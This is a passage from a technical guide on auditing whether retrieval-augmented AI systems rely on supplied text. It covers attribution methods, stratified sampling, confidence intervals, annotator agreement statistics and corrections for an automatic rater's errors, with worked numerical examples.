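Cohen-Wang and colleagues validated the scores in two ways. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the original answer fell. They also made new copies of the text with random sentences removed, used the scores to predict which copies would make the answer more or less likely, and calculated the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. They ran both checks on answering questions about Wikipedia articles and on summarizing news stories, and compared the method with attention, gradients and removing one sentence at a time. They report that it effectively identified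 the sentences responsible for an answer. Because both checks remove text, they validate the scores as measures of how much the answer depends on each sentence.

The scores also depend on the answer's exact wording. If a supplied sentence only led the model to write "the Emperor Penguin is the tallest" instead of "the largest penguin is the Emperor", removing it could make the original wording much less likely without changing the answer. An auditor can reduce this problem by scoring only the words that state the answer. But that calculation treats everything the model wrote before those words as given, so if the penguin's name already appeared in an earlier sentence of the response, the supplied text may seem to have had no effect.

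### Tracing words with gradients

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called MIRAGE. It first compares the model's predictions for each word of the answer with and without the supplied text, and keeps the words whose predictions changed most. For each of these, it finds the word the model would have preferred without the text. It then calculates how sensitive the difference in probability between the two words is to tiny changes in each word of the supplied text. These sensitivities are called gradients, and MIRAGE cites the documents with the largest gradients.

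The comparison in the first step is a small removal test, so it can miss the same cases. If the supplied text raises the probability of "Berlin" only from 0.97 to 0.99, MIRAGE will probably not search for a source. The gradients are also limited, because they measure the effect of a tiny change, which can differ from the effect of removing a word.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human labels on 1,144 examples in five languages. The best version, which used 142 labelled examples to set its threshold, matched the human labels 86.7% of the time. Agreement was 83.4% for a version that needed no labelled examples and 84.2% for an entailment model with machine translation.

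But the annotators had labelled whether each document *supported* the answer, not whether the model had used it. A perfect measure of use would disagree with their labels whenever a model ignored a supporting document and answered from memory. High agreement therefore shows that MIRAGE can find supporting documents about as well as an entailment model, which does not examine the internals of the answering model.

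ContextCite needs a model's probabilities and MIRAGE needs its internal calculations, which companies often keep private. One workaround is to run the analysis on a smaller open model. *AttriBoT* (2024), which presents techniques to reduce the computation such analyses need, found that smaller stand-ins match the original model's results less closely. Using a stand-in is especially risky when testing whether a model read an answer in the supplied text or remembered it, because a small model may have to look up a fact there that the larger one already knows.

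## Drawing the sample

Auditors usually check only a sample of answers, because reading the supplied text closely and repeating questions take time or computing. A sample can describe only the population it came from, such as a system's answers to one published test or to last month's customers.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, treat that population as a fixed pool and seek the figure that people would reach by labelling every answer in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. If an auditor labels all 1,000 answers in a pool and finds relevant knowledge in 61.6% of them, that figure has no sampling error as a description of the pool. As an estimate for similar questions, it has a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. Generalising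 to similar questions also requires the pool's questions to be representative, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

### Sampling correct and wrong answers separately

The simplest design draws at random from all the answers. If a model is right 80% of the time, a random sample of 200 will contain only about 40 errors. Drawing 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, as Mitra and colleagues did, provides more errors to examine, but the combined sample no longer has the same proportion of errors as the full set. The auditor therefore has to weight each group by its share of all answers, as in this invented example.

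| | Share of all answers | Relevant knowledge present | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 67 of 100 | 53.6% |
| Wrong | 20% | 40 of 100 | 8.0% |
| All answers | 100% | | 61.6% |

Adding up the raw counts would give 107 of 200, or 53.5%, but that would overweight errors, which make up half the sample and only a fifth of the population.

The distortion is worse if the auditor measures how often the model is right when it has relevant knowledge. In the raw sample, 67 of the 107 answers with relevant knowledge (63%) are correct. Weighting raises this to 87% (53.6/61.6), and it raises the figure for answers without relevant knowledge from 35% to 69%.

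Equal samples make the overall rate slightly less precise, with a margin of error of about 7.6 points, compared with 6.7 for a random sample of 200. But they shrink the margin for the wrong answers from about 15 points to 10. An auditor who cares only about the overall rate can use Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. Here that would mean about 159 correct answers and 41 wrong ones, almost the same as a random sample.

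### Intervals for small samples

Another sample of 100 correct answers would probably not contain exactly 67 with relevant knowledge. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true share, calculated by a method that should capture it in about 95% of repeated samples. For a share p in a sample of n, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.67 and n = 100, the centre is 0.664 and the margin is 0.091, so the interval runs from about 57% to 75%. For 12 cases in 100, the interval is about 7% to 20%. For 8 in 100, the number of abductive questions that BERT got right despite negative knowledge, it is about 4% to 15%, so the true share could be more than three times as large at one end as at the other.

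A more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is less reliable for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a stated assumption about which scores are likely and updates it with the data.

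The familiar formula fails completely when a category never appears, because it gives an interval of zero width. If a category makes up a share p of the population, the chance of missing it in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for n = 100 gives p = 2.95%, close to the handy approximation 3/n. So an auditor who finds no doubtful answer keys in 100 answers can say with 95% confidence that they affect less than about 3% of the population. In a pool of 10,000 answers, that still allows for almost 300. (The Wilson interval's upper end is 3.7%, because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one.)

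*Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes a Bayesian method that estimates the shares of all the labels together. In its simplest form, it adds one to each label's count before calculating the shares. With six labels and 100 answers, a label that never appeared would get an estimate of 1/106, or 0.9%. This estimate depends partly on how many labels the auditor chose, so it is safer to report the upper bound as well.

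### Telling two systems apart

*Don't Pass@k* advises declaring a difference only when two intervals do not overlap, which is stricter than necessary. If relevant knowledge is present in 67 of 100 answers from one system and 50 of 100 from another, the Wilson intervals overlap, at 57–75% and 40–60%. But if the systems were the same, a gap this large would occur only about once in 75 comparisons.

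To plan a comparison of two separate samples, an auditor can use

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

for the number of answers from each system. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The required sample grows quickly as the gap narrows.

| True shares | Answers needed from each system |
|---|---|
| 67% and 47% | 93 |
| 67% and 57% | 366 |
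| 67% and 62% | 1,434 |

Samples of 100 can therefore reveal a gap of 20 points but will usually miss one of 10.

Testing both systems on the same questions can considerably reduce the number needed. Suppose that only the first of two retrievers supplies relevant knowledge for 15% of the questions, and only the second does for 5%. The gap is again 10 points, but about 150 questions are enough, because the other 80% add no noise to the comparison. Miller recommends this paired approach whenever two models answer the same questions. In his planning example, with paired scores between 0 and 1, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions.

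Pairing is harder if the auditor compares only correct answers, because the two systems will have answered different questions correctly. Restricting the comparison to questions that both got right would leave out those on which the systems differ most.

### Choices that bias the result

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias from leaving out answers that belong in the sample. In the invented example, inspecting only incorrect answers would give a rate of 40% instead of 61.6%, however many the auditor read.

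Test makers often drop questions that models can answer without the supplied text. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory systems for AI agents, removed 190 of its 1,604 questions because at least two of three models answered them correctly without the case file. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, discards multiple-choice questions that two models both answer correctly. Dropping such questions makes sense when testing how well systems use new information, but in an audit it makes the system look much more dependent on the supplied text than it usually is.

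The two invented models in the first section's table show how large the effect can be. Each answered 75 of 100 questions correctly open-book and 60 closed-book. If we drop the 60 questions that each model got right closed-book, model A's open-book score falls to 15 of 40 (37.5%), while model B's rises to 35 of 40 (87.5%). The filter also removes all 20 questions that model B got right closed-book and wrong with the text, so the results no longer reflect the harm the text did.

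Filtering questions with one model can also disadvantage related models. TruthfulQA was built partly by discarding questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that other GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered part of the test. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that model rankings changed depending on which model was used as the filter.

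An auditor can keep the easy questions and report them separately. *ERA* (2026), a method for training models to respond "I don't know", divides questions by whether the model can answer without the retrieved text and whether that text supports the answer. An auditor could use these four groups as strata, sampling from each separately. The auditor can then study dependence among the questions the model can't answer alone, and weight the results from all four groups by their share of all questions to describe the whole system.

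Keeping only questions with marked evidence has a similar effect, since evidence is easiest to mark where a document states the fact plainly. Suppose 600 of 1,000 questions have marked evidence, and the system supplies relevant knowledge for 80% of those but only 35% of the rest. An audit of the marked questions would give a rate of 80%, but the rate across all 1,000 is 62%. Xia's measure of how much of the possible improvement a model recovers is also limited to questions with marked passages.

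Auditors can also bias a result by choosing categories after reading the cases. With enough possible categories, one will probably look more common among the errors by luck. If an auditor makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Mitra and colleagues describe drawing their samples and then identifying broad categories, so they may have fitted the categories to those cases. A better method is to develop the categories on a few dozen answers, write down the rules and then draw a fresh sample.

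### Questions that share a source

The intervals above assume that each answer provides independent information. But if five questions concern the same document and the retriever misses it, the auditor will probably record five failures with a single cause. With m questions per source, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between labels from the same source. Suppose a sample of 100 answers comes from 20 documents with five questions each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the sample is worth only about 33 independent answers. For a share of 67%, the Wilson interval widens from 57–75% to 50–80%.

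The correlation can be much higher than that. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a test whose maths problems are variants of a limited number of templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the sample had ten variants of each of ten templates. From the estimated correlation of 0.74, the formula predicts a 2.8-fold increase, but the standard deviation rose about 3.5-fold. The formula underestimated the increase because drawing 100 templates took up much of the available pool, so those scores varied less than the formula assumes.

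For software tasks grouped by code repository, the correlation was only 0.037. Qiu's results are about whether models answer correctly, but labels describing the state of the knowledge could well be more similar within a source, because related questions often retrieve the same passages.

Miller recommends using clustered standard errors to account for these correlations. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones. But Bowyer and colleagues show that clustered errors are also unreliable when there are few sources. Qiu tried a related method, which resamples whole sources from the evaluated set. With tasks from two repositories, its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Differences between sources can't be measured with a sample from only one, so Qiu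 estimates the correlation from earlier results. An auditor who can choose the questions can avoid most of the problem by drawing one per document.

### Labelling many answers and checking some by hand

Automatic raters can label thousands of answers, but if their labels are used alone, their mistakes carry over into the result. A two-stage design uses the rater's labels to organise a smaller sample for people to label. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes a medical precedent, in which software assigns a rough diagnosis to every patient and people review the charts of only some.

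For an audit, the design has four steps.

1. Run the automatic rater on every answer in the population.
2. Divide the answers into strata by whether they are correct and what the rater decided.
3. Draw answers at random from each stratum, and have people label them without seeing the rater's verdict.
4. Multiply the rate that people find in each stratum by the stratum's share of the population, and add the results.

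In this invented example, people check 500 of 10,000 answers.

| Stratum | Answers | Checked | Relevant knowledge, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, rater finds knowledge | 5,200 | 260 | 247 (95%) |
| Correct, rater finds none | 2,800 | 140 | 21 (15%) |
| Wrong, rater finds knowledge | 800 | 40 | 34 (85%) |
| Wrong, rater finds none | 1,200 | 60 | 6 (10%) |

The weighted rate is again 61.6%, with a margin of about 2.5 points. A simple random sample of 500 answers would have a margin of 4.3 points, and matching the two-stage design's margin would take about 1,450. The rater's own figure is 60%, which is close only because its errors in the two directions nearly cancel.

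Liu and colleagues tested such designs on 19 systems that cite evidence for their answers. People had already judged whether the evidence supported each of 1,000 answers per system, so the researchers could make an estimate from 250 of those labels and compare it with the result from all 1,000. Dividing the answers into ten strata by an automatic score cut the average squared error by a third to two thirds for most systems.

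The researchers sampled each stratum in proportion to its size. Sampling more heavily where the scores implied uncertainty helped for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from halving the squared error to raising it by 72%. In the worst case, the scores implied near certainty about a stratum in which people rejected 23% of the answers, so the method sampled five answers there instead of 25. A small pilot with human labelers can show where labels actually vary, but when the researchers reused the pilot's labels in the final estimate, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Proportional sampling is therefore the safer starting point.

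Another method corrects the rater's overall figure. In its simplest form, *prediction-powered inference* takes the rater's average over the unchecked answers and adds the average difference (human minus automatic) between the labels in the checked sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the resulting estimate is unbiased even if the rater is biased. The correction adds little if the auditor has already used the scores to form strata. In the main tests by Liu and colleagues, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

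Sometimes the human labels come from a different set of answers, with a different mix of cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then recommend an older correction,

corrected rate = (rater's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the rater detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rejects. In the example, these are 91.2% and 90.1%, which correct the rater's 60% to 61.6%. The correction works if the rater has the same two error rates on both sets, even when relevant knowledge is more common in one. The error rates may differ if one set has more near misses. The correction is also unstable when the rater is little better than chance, because its denominator is close to zero and a few human labels can change the result greatly.

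## Whether the labels can be trusted

The methods in the last section assume that the human labels are correct. But two careful people can label the same question and supplied text differently, and a larger sample doesn't solve that. Mitra and colleagues don't report how many people did the labelling for their 2019 audit, or give any agreement figure. An interval such as the 57% to 75% calculated earlier accounts only for sampling error. If another reader would have changed one label in ten, mostly in the same direction, the true range is considerably wider.

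### Why annotators disagree

In one abductive question, Tim needs a fruit to eat and finally finds some fresh grapes. The two possible explanations are that he went to a nearby supermarket or that he looked for a long time in the messy fridge. In the retrieved story, Tim looks in the kitchen, almost gives up and then finds the grapes. Mitra and colleagues classify this knowledge as relevant but "not completely exact".

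Annotators could easily disagree about whether the needed fact is that Tim searched at home, which is in the story, or that he searched the fridge, which is not.

They could also disagree about how much inference to allow. Most readers will infer a fridge from "kitchen" and a long search from "almost gave up," but they use their own knowledge of kitchens to do it. Joren and colleagues let a reader combine up to four facts as long as the text supplies the connections. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a software package for building and testing retrieval systems, uses a stricter rule. Its annotators accept a statement only if the text contains it or clearly and directly implies it, and they reject a compound statement if an important part lacks support. In doubtful cases they go by the most literal evidence. Under that rule, the story probably doesn't support the inference that there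 was a fridge.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human and GPT-4o judgements of whether passages supported the sentences that cited them, and found that the two differed mainly over partial support.

Labelers may agree more when the question is concrete. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026), two language models scored the same answers on four criteria. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.81 for how well an answer connected findings from at least two papers, but 0.04 for general groundedness. Four criteria are too few to show that concreteness caused the difference, and people may not behave like the models. Still, asking labelers "does the text say where Tim searched?" seems safer than asking "is the text relevant?"

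Knowing the model's answer can also bias an annotator's judgement. An annotator who has seen the model choose the fridge has a reason to read the story as supporting that answer. Mitra and colleagues could hardly have avoided this, because they used separate categories for correct answers and errors.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested how strongly suggested labels influence annotators. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose labels that overlapped with the model's far more than those who didn't. The overlap rose by 40% or more when a label counted only if three annotators chose it. All five annotators were also more likely to agree when the suggestions were already filled in on the form.

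A suggested label can bias people towards the model's errors, but it can also help them avoid their own. In the TREC comparison, human labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when people started from scratch and 72% when they edited existing labels. An independent person who rejudged the disagreements sided more often with GPT-4o than with the first human judge, and some of the human mistakes came from careless reading. Both effects raise agreement, so we can't tell from the increase alone whether the suggested labels biased people.

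### What to hide and when to adjudicate

An annotator judging the state of the knowledge needs the question, the options and all the text that reached the model. The form should hide the model's answer, whether it was right, which system produced it, the automatic rater's verdict and the other annotators' labels. Joren and colleagues' experts labelled cases without using the answer key or any model's response. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, acknowledges that its form showed annotators the automatic judge's verdict, which biased them towards it.

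The answer key is harder to handle because an auditor also has to check whether it is right. One solution is to show it last. The annotator first records which option the text favours and whether the text settles the question, then sees the key and judges whether it is acceptable. The auditor can work out the final label afterwards, in the order given earlier.

Blinding is often incomplete. Cochran didn't tell his annotators that the claims came from two systems, but one system's passages were so much longer that a length cut-off alone would have matched 97% of the items to the right system. For some tasks, blinding is impossible. Leung and colleagues had to look at both the wrong answer and the right one to decide which stage of the system had failed.

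Agreement figures should use the independent labels made before anyone discusses a case. A third person can then settle the disagreements, again without seeing the rater's verdict. *Optimizing Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Medical Content for Spaced Repetition Learning* (2025) used a third annotator only for large disagreements. It counted a split between "fully relevant" and "partially relevant" as partial agreement and left it unsettled. On credibility, its annotators agreed fully in 38% of cases, and in 66% when partial agreement counted. Leaving partial agreements unsettled saves work, but an audit of supplied knowledge often measures the difference between full and partial support, so those cases need settling too.

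If the same dispute recurs, the instructions are probably at fault, and it is better to rewrite them and label a fresh sample than to settle the cases one by one. A few cases, possibly including the dog-park sentence, will stay unresolved however good the instructions are. The auditor can report the result under both labelings of those cases.

*DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, sensibly keeps its automatic judge from influencing the main figures. Annotators first labelled everything independently. They then reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, this time seeing its label and reasons, and said whether its label was acceptable. The paper reports this second round separately and warns against reading it as independent agreement. Such a review can only make the judge look better, because annotators don't revisit the cases where they and the judge made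 the same mistake.

### Raw agreement and kappa

*Raw agreement*, written pₒ, is the share of items that two raters label the same way. Some of this agreement will be due to chance. Two people who each label 90% of texts "sufficient" at random will agree 82% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* allows for this by comparing raw agreement with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

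Multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products gives pₑ. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Leung and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate kappa for their tool, which assigns each error to a stage of the retrieval system. They examined 406 answers that the tool had marked wrong, found that 29 were not errors, and labelled the other 377 by hand.

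| Label given by people | Tool: chunking | Tool: retrieval | Tool: reranking | Tool: generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 49 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
| Retrieval | 24 | 85 | 12 | 40 | 161 |
| Reranking | 6 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | 62 | 93 |
| Total | 83 | 127 | 45 | 122 | 377 |

The labels match in 49 + 85 + 22 + 62 = 218 cases, so pₒ is 218/377, or 57.8%. The agreement expected by chance is

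(77 × 83 + 161 × 127 + 46 × 45 + 93 × 122) / 377² = 0.283,

which gives κ = (0.578 − 0.283) / (1 − 0.283) = 0.41. The tool gets about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The table also shows that the tool attributed more errors to generation than people did, 122 compared with 93. People agreed with only 62 of the tool's 122 and traced 40 of the others to retrieval. A developer who relied on the tool would therefore spend too much time on the model and too little on retrieval.

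On the 16 detailed types of error, the tool matched the human labels 40.3% of the time. Each type belongs to one stage, so the tool can't get the type right if it gets the stage wrong. When it had the stage right, it picked the right type about 70% of the time (40.3/57.8). Leung and colleagues also tried giving a language model all the information in a single prompt, but it matched the human labels less often, at 41.1% for the stage and 31.1% for the type.

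The tool chose each error's type by asking a language model ten times. For 541 of the 832 errors in the full set (65%), at least nine of the ten replies were the same. This consistency is a poor guide to accuracy, because a model can repeat a wrong label as consistently as a right one.

It is hard to say how good 57.8% is, because the table compares the tool with people but doesn't compare people with each other. Leung and colleagues did the labelling themselves, saying it takes expert knowledge of such systems. The tool is doing fairly well if two experts would agree on only 70% of these errors, but not if they would agree on 95%.

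### When one label dominates

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all items get the same label. Rehman and colleagues asked two annotators whether retrieved passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* supported each of 30 statements. One annotator accepted all 30 and the other accepted 29, so raw agreement is 96.7%. Chance agreement is also 96.7%, from (1 × 29/30) + (0 × 1/30), so kappa is 0.

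*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Let πₖ be the average of the two raters' shares for label k, and q the number of labels. Then

pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q − 1).

In the *Alice* example, the average share is 59/60 for "supported" and 1/60 for "unsupported", so pₑ is 2 × 59/60 × 1/60, or 0.033. AC1 is (0.967 − 0.033) / (1 − 0.033) = 0.966. The two statistics are usually close when the labels are more evenly spread. For the table from Leung and colleagues, AC1 is 0.45.

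A kappa of 0 plainly misdescribes two annotators who differed on one of 30 statements. But 0.966 is a little too high, because they disagreed on the only statement that either of them labeled unsupported.

Some low kappas can't be dismissed this way. Rehman and colleagues also compared the annotators with an automatic judge, a language model that checks whether the passages support each statement in a generated answer. These are the results for 175 statements about a policy document.

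| | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator and annotator | 95.4% | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| Judge and annotators (average) | 93.1% | −0.010 | 0.926 |

Despite its 93.1% agreement, the judge would be of little use to an auditor who wants to find unsupported statements, because it seldom picked out the ones the annotators did. Rehman and colleagues describe the agreement as very strong and attribute the low kappa to the lopsided labels. However, the two annotators reached a kappa of 0.615 on the same lopsided set because they often picked out the same unsupported statements.

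No single statistic is enough when one label is rare. It is best to report the full table of counts, as Leung and colleagues do. Otherwise, an auditor can report how many of the items given the rare label by at least one rater got it from both. In the *Alice* example, that is none out of one.

### Expert audits in law and medicine

Specialists can agree fairly well on such labels. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents, and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They judged whether each response was correct and, if so, whether its sources supported it. A response that rightly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but "misgrounded". They count misgrounded responses as hallucinations, along with false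 statements. By this measure, two of the tools hallucinated on more than one question in six, and the other on one in three.

Three labellers split the responses between them. A fourth then graded a random sample of 48 using only the written criteria, without seeing the first labels or talking to the other three. The labels matched in 41 of the 48 cases (85.4%), with a kappa of 0.77. This design takes little extra labelling, and many audits could copy it to test whether the written criteria are enough for a newcomer. The sample is small, however, so the agreement rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 93% by the Wilson formula.

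The figure also covers only the final label (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated). "Hallucinated" includes both false answers and true answers that cite the wrong source. Two labellers could therefore agree on this label but disagree about the source, which matters most when checking whether an answer relies on the supplied knowledge.

For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgements about 800 answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Only 22% of the retrieved passages supported any statement that a correct answer needed. Two experts labelled some items independently, and Kim and colleagues measured their agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

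| What the experts judged | Items | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage supports a needed statement | 1,280 | 0.757 | 0.638–0.852 |
| Whether a cited reference matches a retrieved passage | 416 | 0.926 | 0.906–0.944 |
| Whether a statement in the answer is true | 972 | 0.512 | 0.372–0.636 |
| Whether the answer covers a needed statement | 328 | 0.742 | 0.666–0.812 |

The high figure for matching references is unsurprising, since the task is close to clerical work. The more useful finding is that the experts agreed less on whether a statement was true than on whether the passage supported it. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the experts drew on their own training and experience to judge truth, as well as the passage and statement in front of them. This is encouraging for audits of supplied knowledge, which mostly check support.

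But the 0.757 doesn't measure whether the experts could tell a sufficient passage from a partial one, which is the hardest distinction. Kim and colleagues merged "support" and "partial support" before calculating it, because some labels were rare. This works for their 22% figure, which counts partial support as relevant.

They also report that retrieval lowered the factual accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by up to 6%, based on the labels with an alpha of 0.512. They defend the comparison by pointing out that one expert judged all the answers to a given question, so a strict expert was equally strict with each version. This addresses differences in strictness but not ordinary labeling mistakes, which make a small difference harder to detect.

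### An automatic scorer that failed its check

Cochran's study shows why researchers should test an automatic rater before using it to compare systems. The study compared a system that retrieved passages from 24 research papers with one that browsed a wiki a language model had compiled from the same papers. Cochran had registered his main predictions in advance, but he later added an unregistered analysis in which GPT-5.4 checked whether each cited claim followed from the text the answer cited. GPT-5.4 judged that the text supported 40.2% of the wiki system's cited claims and 18.9% of the retrieval system's.

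Two annotators then labelled 100 of the claims. Cochran had decided beforehand to trust the scorer only if it agreed with them on at least 70% of claims and kappa reached 0.40. The annotators agreed with each other on 94 claims, with a kappa of 0.81. The scorer agreed with one annotator on 54 claims and with the other on 50.

Part of the cause was a bug in the program, which cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters. The cut affected 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's 241. With the full passages, the retrieval system's rate rose from 18.9% to 53.8%, overtaking the wiki's, which barely moved, at 41.5%. Running the scorer again with the cut still in place changed far fewer verdicts than restoring the full passages did, so random variation can't explain the reversal.

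The repaired scorer agreed with the annotators on 69 and 65 claims but still failed. In every remaining disagreement, the annotators found full support where the scorer found only partial support or, in a few cases, a contradiction. By the annotators' labels, the sources supported 78% of the retrieval system's claims and 78% or 86% of the wiki's, so the two systems did not clearly differ.

Cochran had planned to settle the annotators' disagreements but didn't. The repaired scorer agreed with both annotators on 64 claims and with one of them on each of the six disputed claims. Its agreement with a settled set of labels could therefore be anything from 64% to 70%, and it would reach the 70% mark only if all six settled labels matched the scorer's.

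A useful check also counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because they can cancel out. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge wrongly accepted 8 items and wrongly rejected 16, so its overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points despite 24 mistakes.

### Correcting a rate for the rater's errors

The correction in the last section, which uses a rater's sensitivity and specificity, follows from simple algebra. Let θ be the true share of texts that are sufficient. The observed rate is the share that the rater rightly accepts plus the share that it wrongly accepts:

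observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

The rater that Joren and colleagues used to judge sufficiency makes a good example. Its published scores fit 58 correct verdicts on 62 sufficient texts and 49 on 53 insufficient ones. (Elsewhere the paper's counts are 63 and 52, which makes little difference.) Sensitivity is therefore about 0.935 and specificity about 0.925. On MuSiQue, the rater labelled 44.6% of the texts sufficient. The corrected rate is

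(0.446 + 0.925 − 1) / (0.935 + 0.925 − 1) = 0.371 / 0.860 = 0.43.

The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel at this rate, but they would not if the label were rarer. If the same rater had labeled 10% of texts sufficient, the corrected rate would be about 3%, because most of those labels would be wrong.

The corrected figure is also less precise than the original. With 500 questions, the margin of error for the observed 44.6% is about 4.4 points either way. After the correction it is about 7.6 points, because the two error rates were estimated from only 115 cases. Without more human labels, running the rater on more questions could not reduce the margin below about 5.6 points. Lee and colleagues propose a way to choose how many cases of each kind people should label to narrow the margin.

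An auditor can also find the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and people labelled 164 pairs as a check. The simulation resamples the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing a sensitivity and specificity from the range that the 164 labels allow and applying the formula. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

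The correction can produce impossible values when there are very few labels of one kind. The study of recommended items estimated the specificity for one film catalogue from just three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The greatest risk is that the rater's error rates were measured on a different set of cases. The 115 texts that Joren and colleagues labelled came from four tests other than MuSiQue, so the worked example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the rater does equally well on MuSiQue. On the closely matched MuSiQue pairs that Chen and colleagues used, a newer model's sensitivity and specificity averaged only 0.73. Ordinary MuSiQue texts may be easier to judge, but if that average did apply, the corrected rate would depend almost entirely on how the errors were divided between false positives and false negatives.

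| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate when 44.6% is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.935 | 0.925 | 43% |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 38% |
| 0.56 | 0.90 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.56 | 1% |

A rater's error rates can differ between systems as well as datasets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that using one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Changing the model doesn't affect a rater that is shown only the question and the supplied text, but changing the retriever gives it different texts to judge.

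Cochran's figures suggest that correcting two systems' scores with the same error rates can be misleading. The repaired scorer accepted 47 of the 78 claims that the first annotator judged supported, a sensitivity of 0.60, and none that the annotator rejected. Applying those rates to both systems would raise their scores from 53.8% and 41.5% to about 89% and 69%, a gap of 20 points, but the annotator judged 78% of each system's claims supported. With 50 claims per system, chance could explain some of the difference, but the scorer was probably stricter with the wiki's claims. An auditor comparing two systems should therefore have people label a sample from each and correct each rate separately.

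## What the checks together can and cannot show about reasoning

Different checks can give very different figures for the same answers, even when every label is right. In a hypothetical audit, a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once with the supplied knowledge and once without it.

| | Right with the knowledge | Wrong with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 600 | 50 |
| Wrong without it | 200 | 150 |

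The model gets 800 questions right with the background knowledge and 650 without it. It gets 600 right both times and 200 right only with the knowledge. Auditors find that the knowledge was sufficient to answer 170 of those 200 questions and 390 of the 600. For each of the 390, they edit the fact that determines the answer and ask again, and 273 answers change to match the edit.

There are at least four ways to say how many of the 800 correct answers "rely on the knowledge".

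| What counts as relying on the knowledge | Answers | Share of 800 | Question the figure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge was sufficient | 170 + 390 = 560 | 70% | How often could the model have found the answer in the text? |
| The model was wrong without it | 200 | 25% | How often was the model right only when it had the text? |
| Both of these | 170 | 21% | How often was it right only with the text, when the text had enough information to explain why? |
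| Both of these, or the answer followed an edit | 170 + 273 = 443 | 55% | How often was the text sufficient, and the answer sensitive to removing or editing it? |

The 70% measures the text more than the model, which might have answered everything from memory. The 25% excludes every overdetermined answer, no matter how closely the model read the text. The 55% combines two different findings. The auditors know what happened without the original text for the 170 answers, and how the model responded to a different text for the 273.

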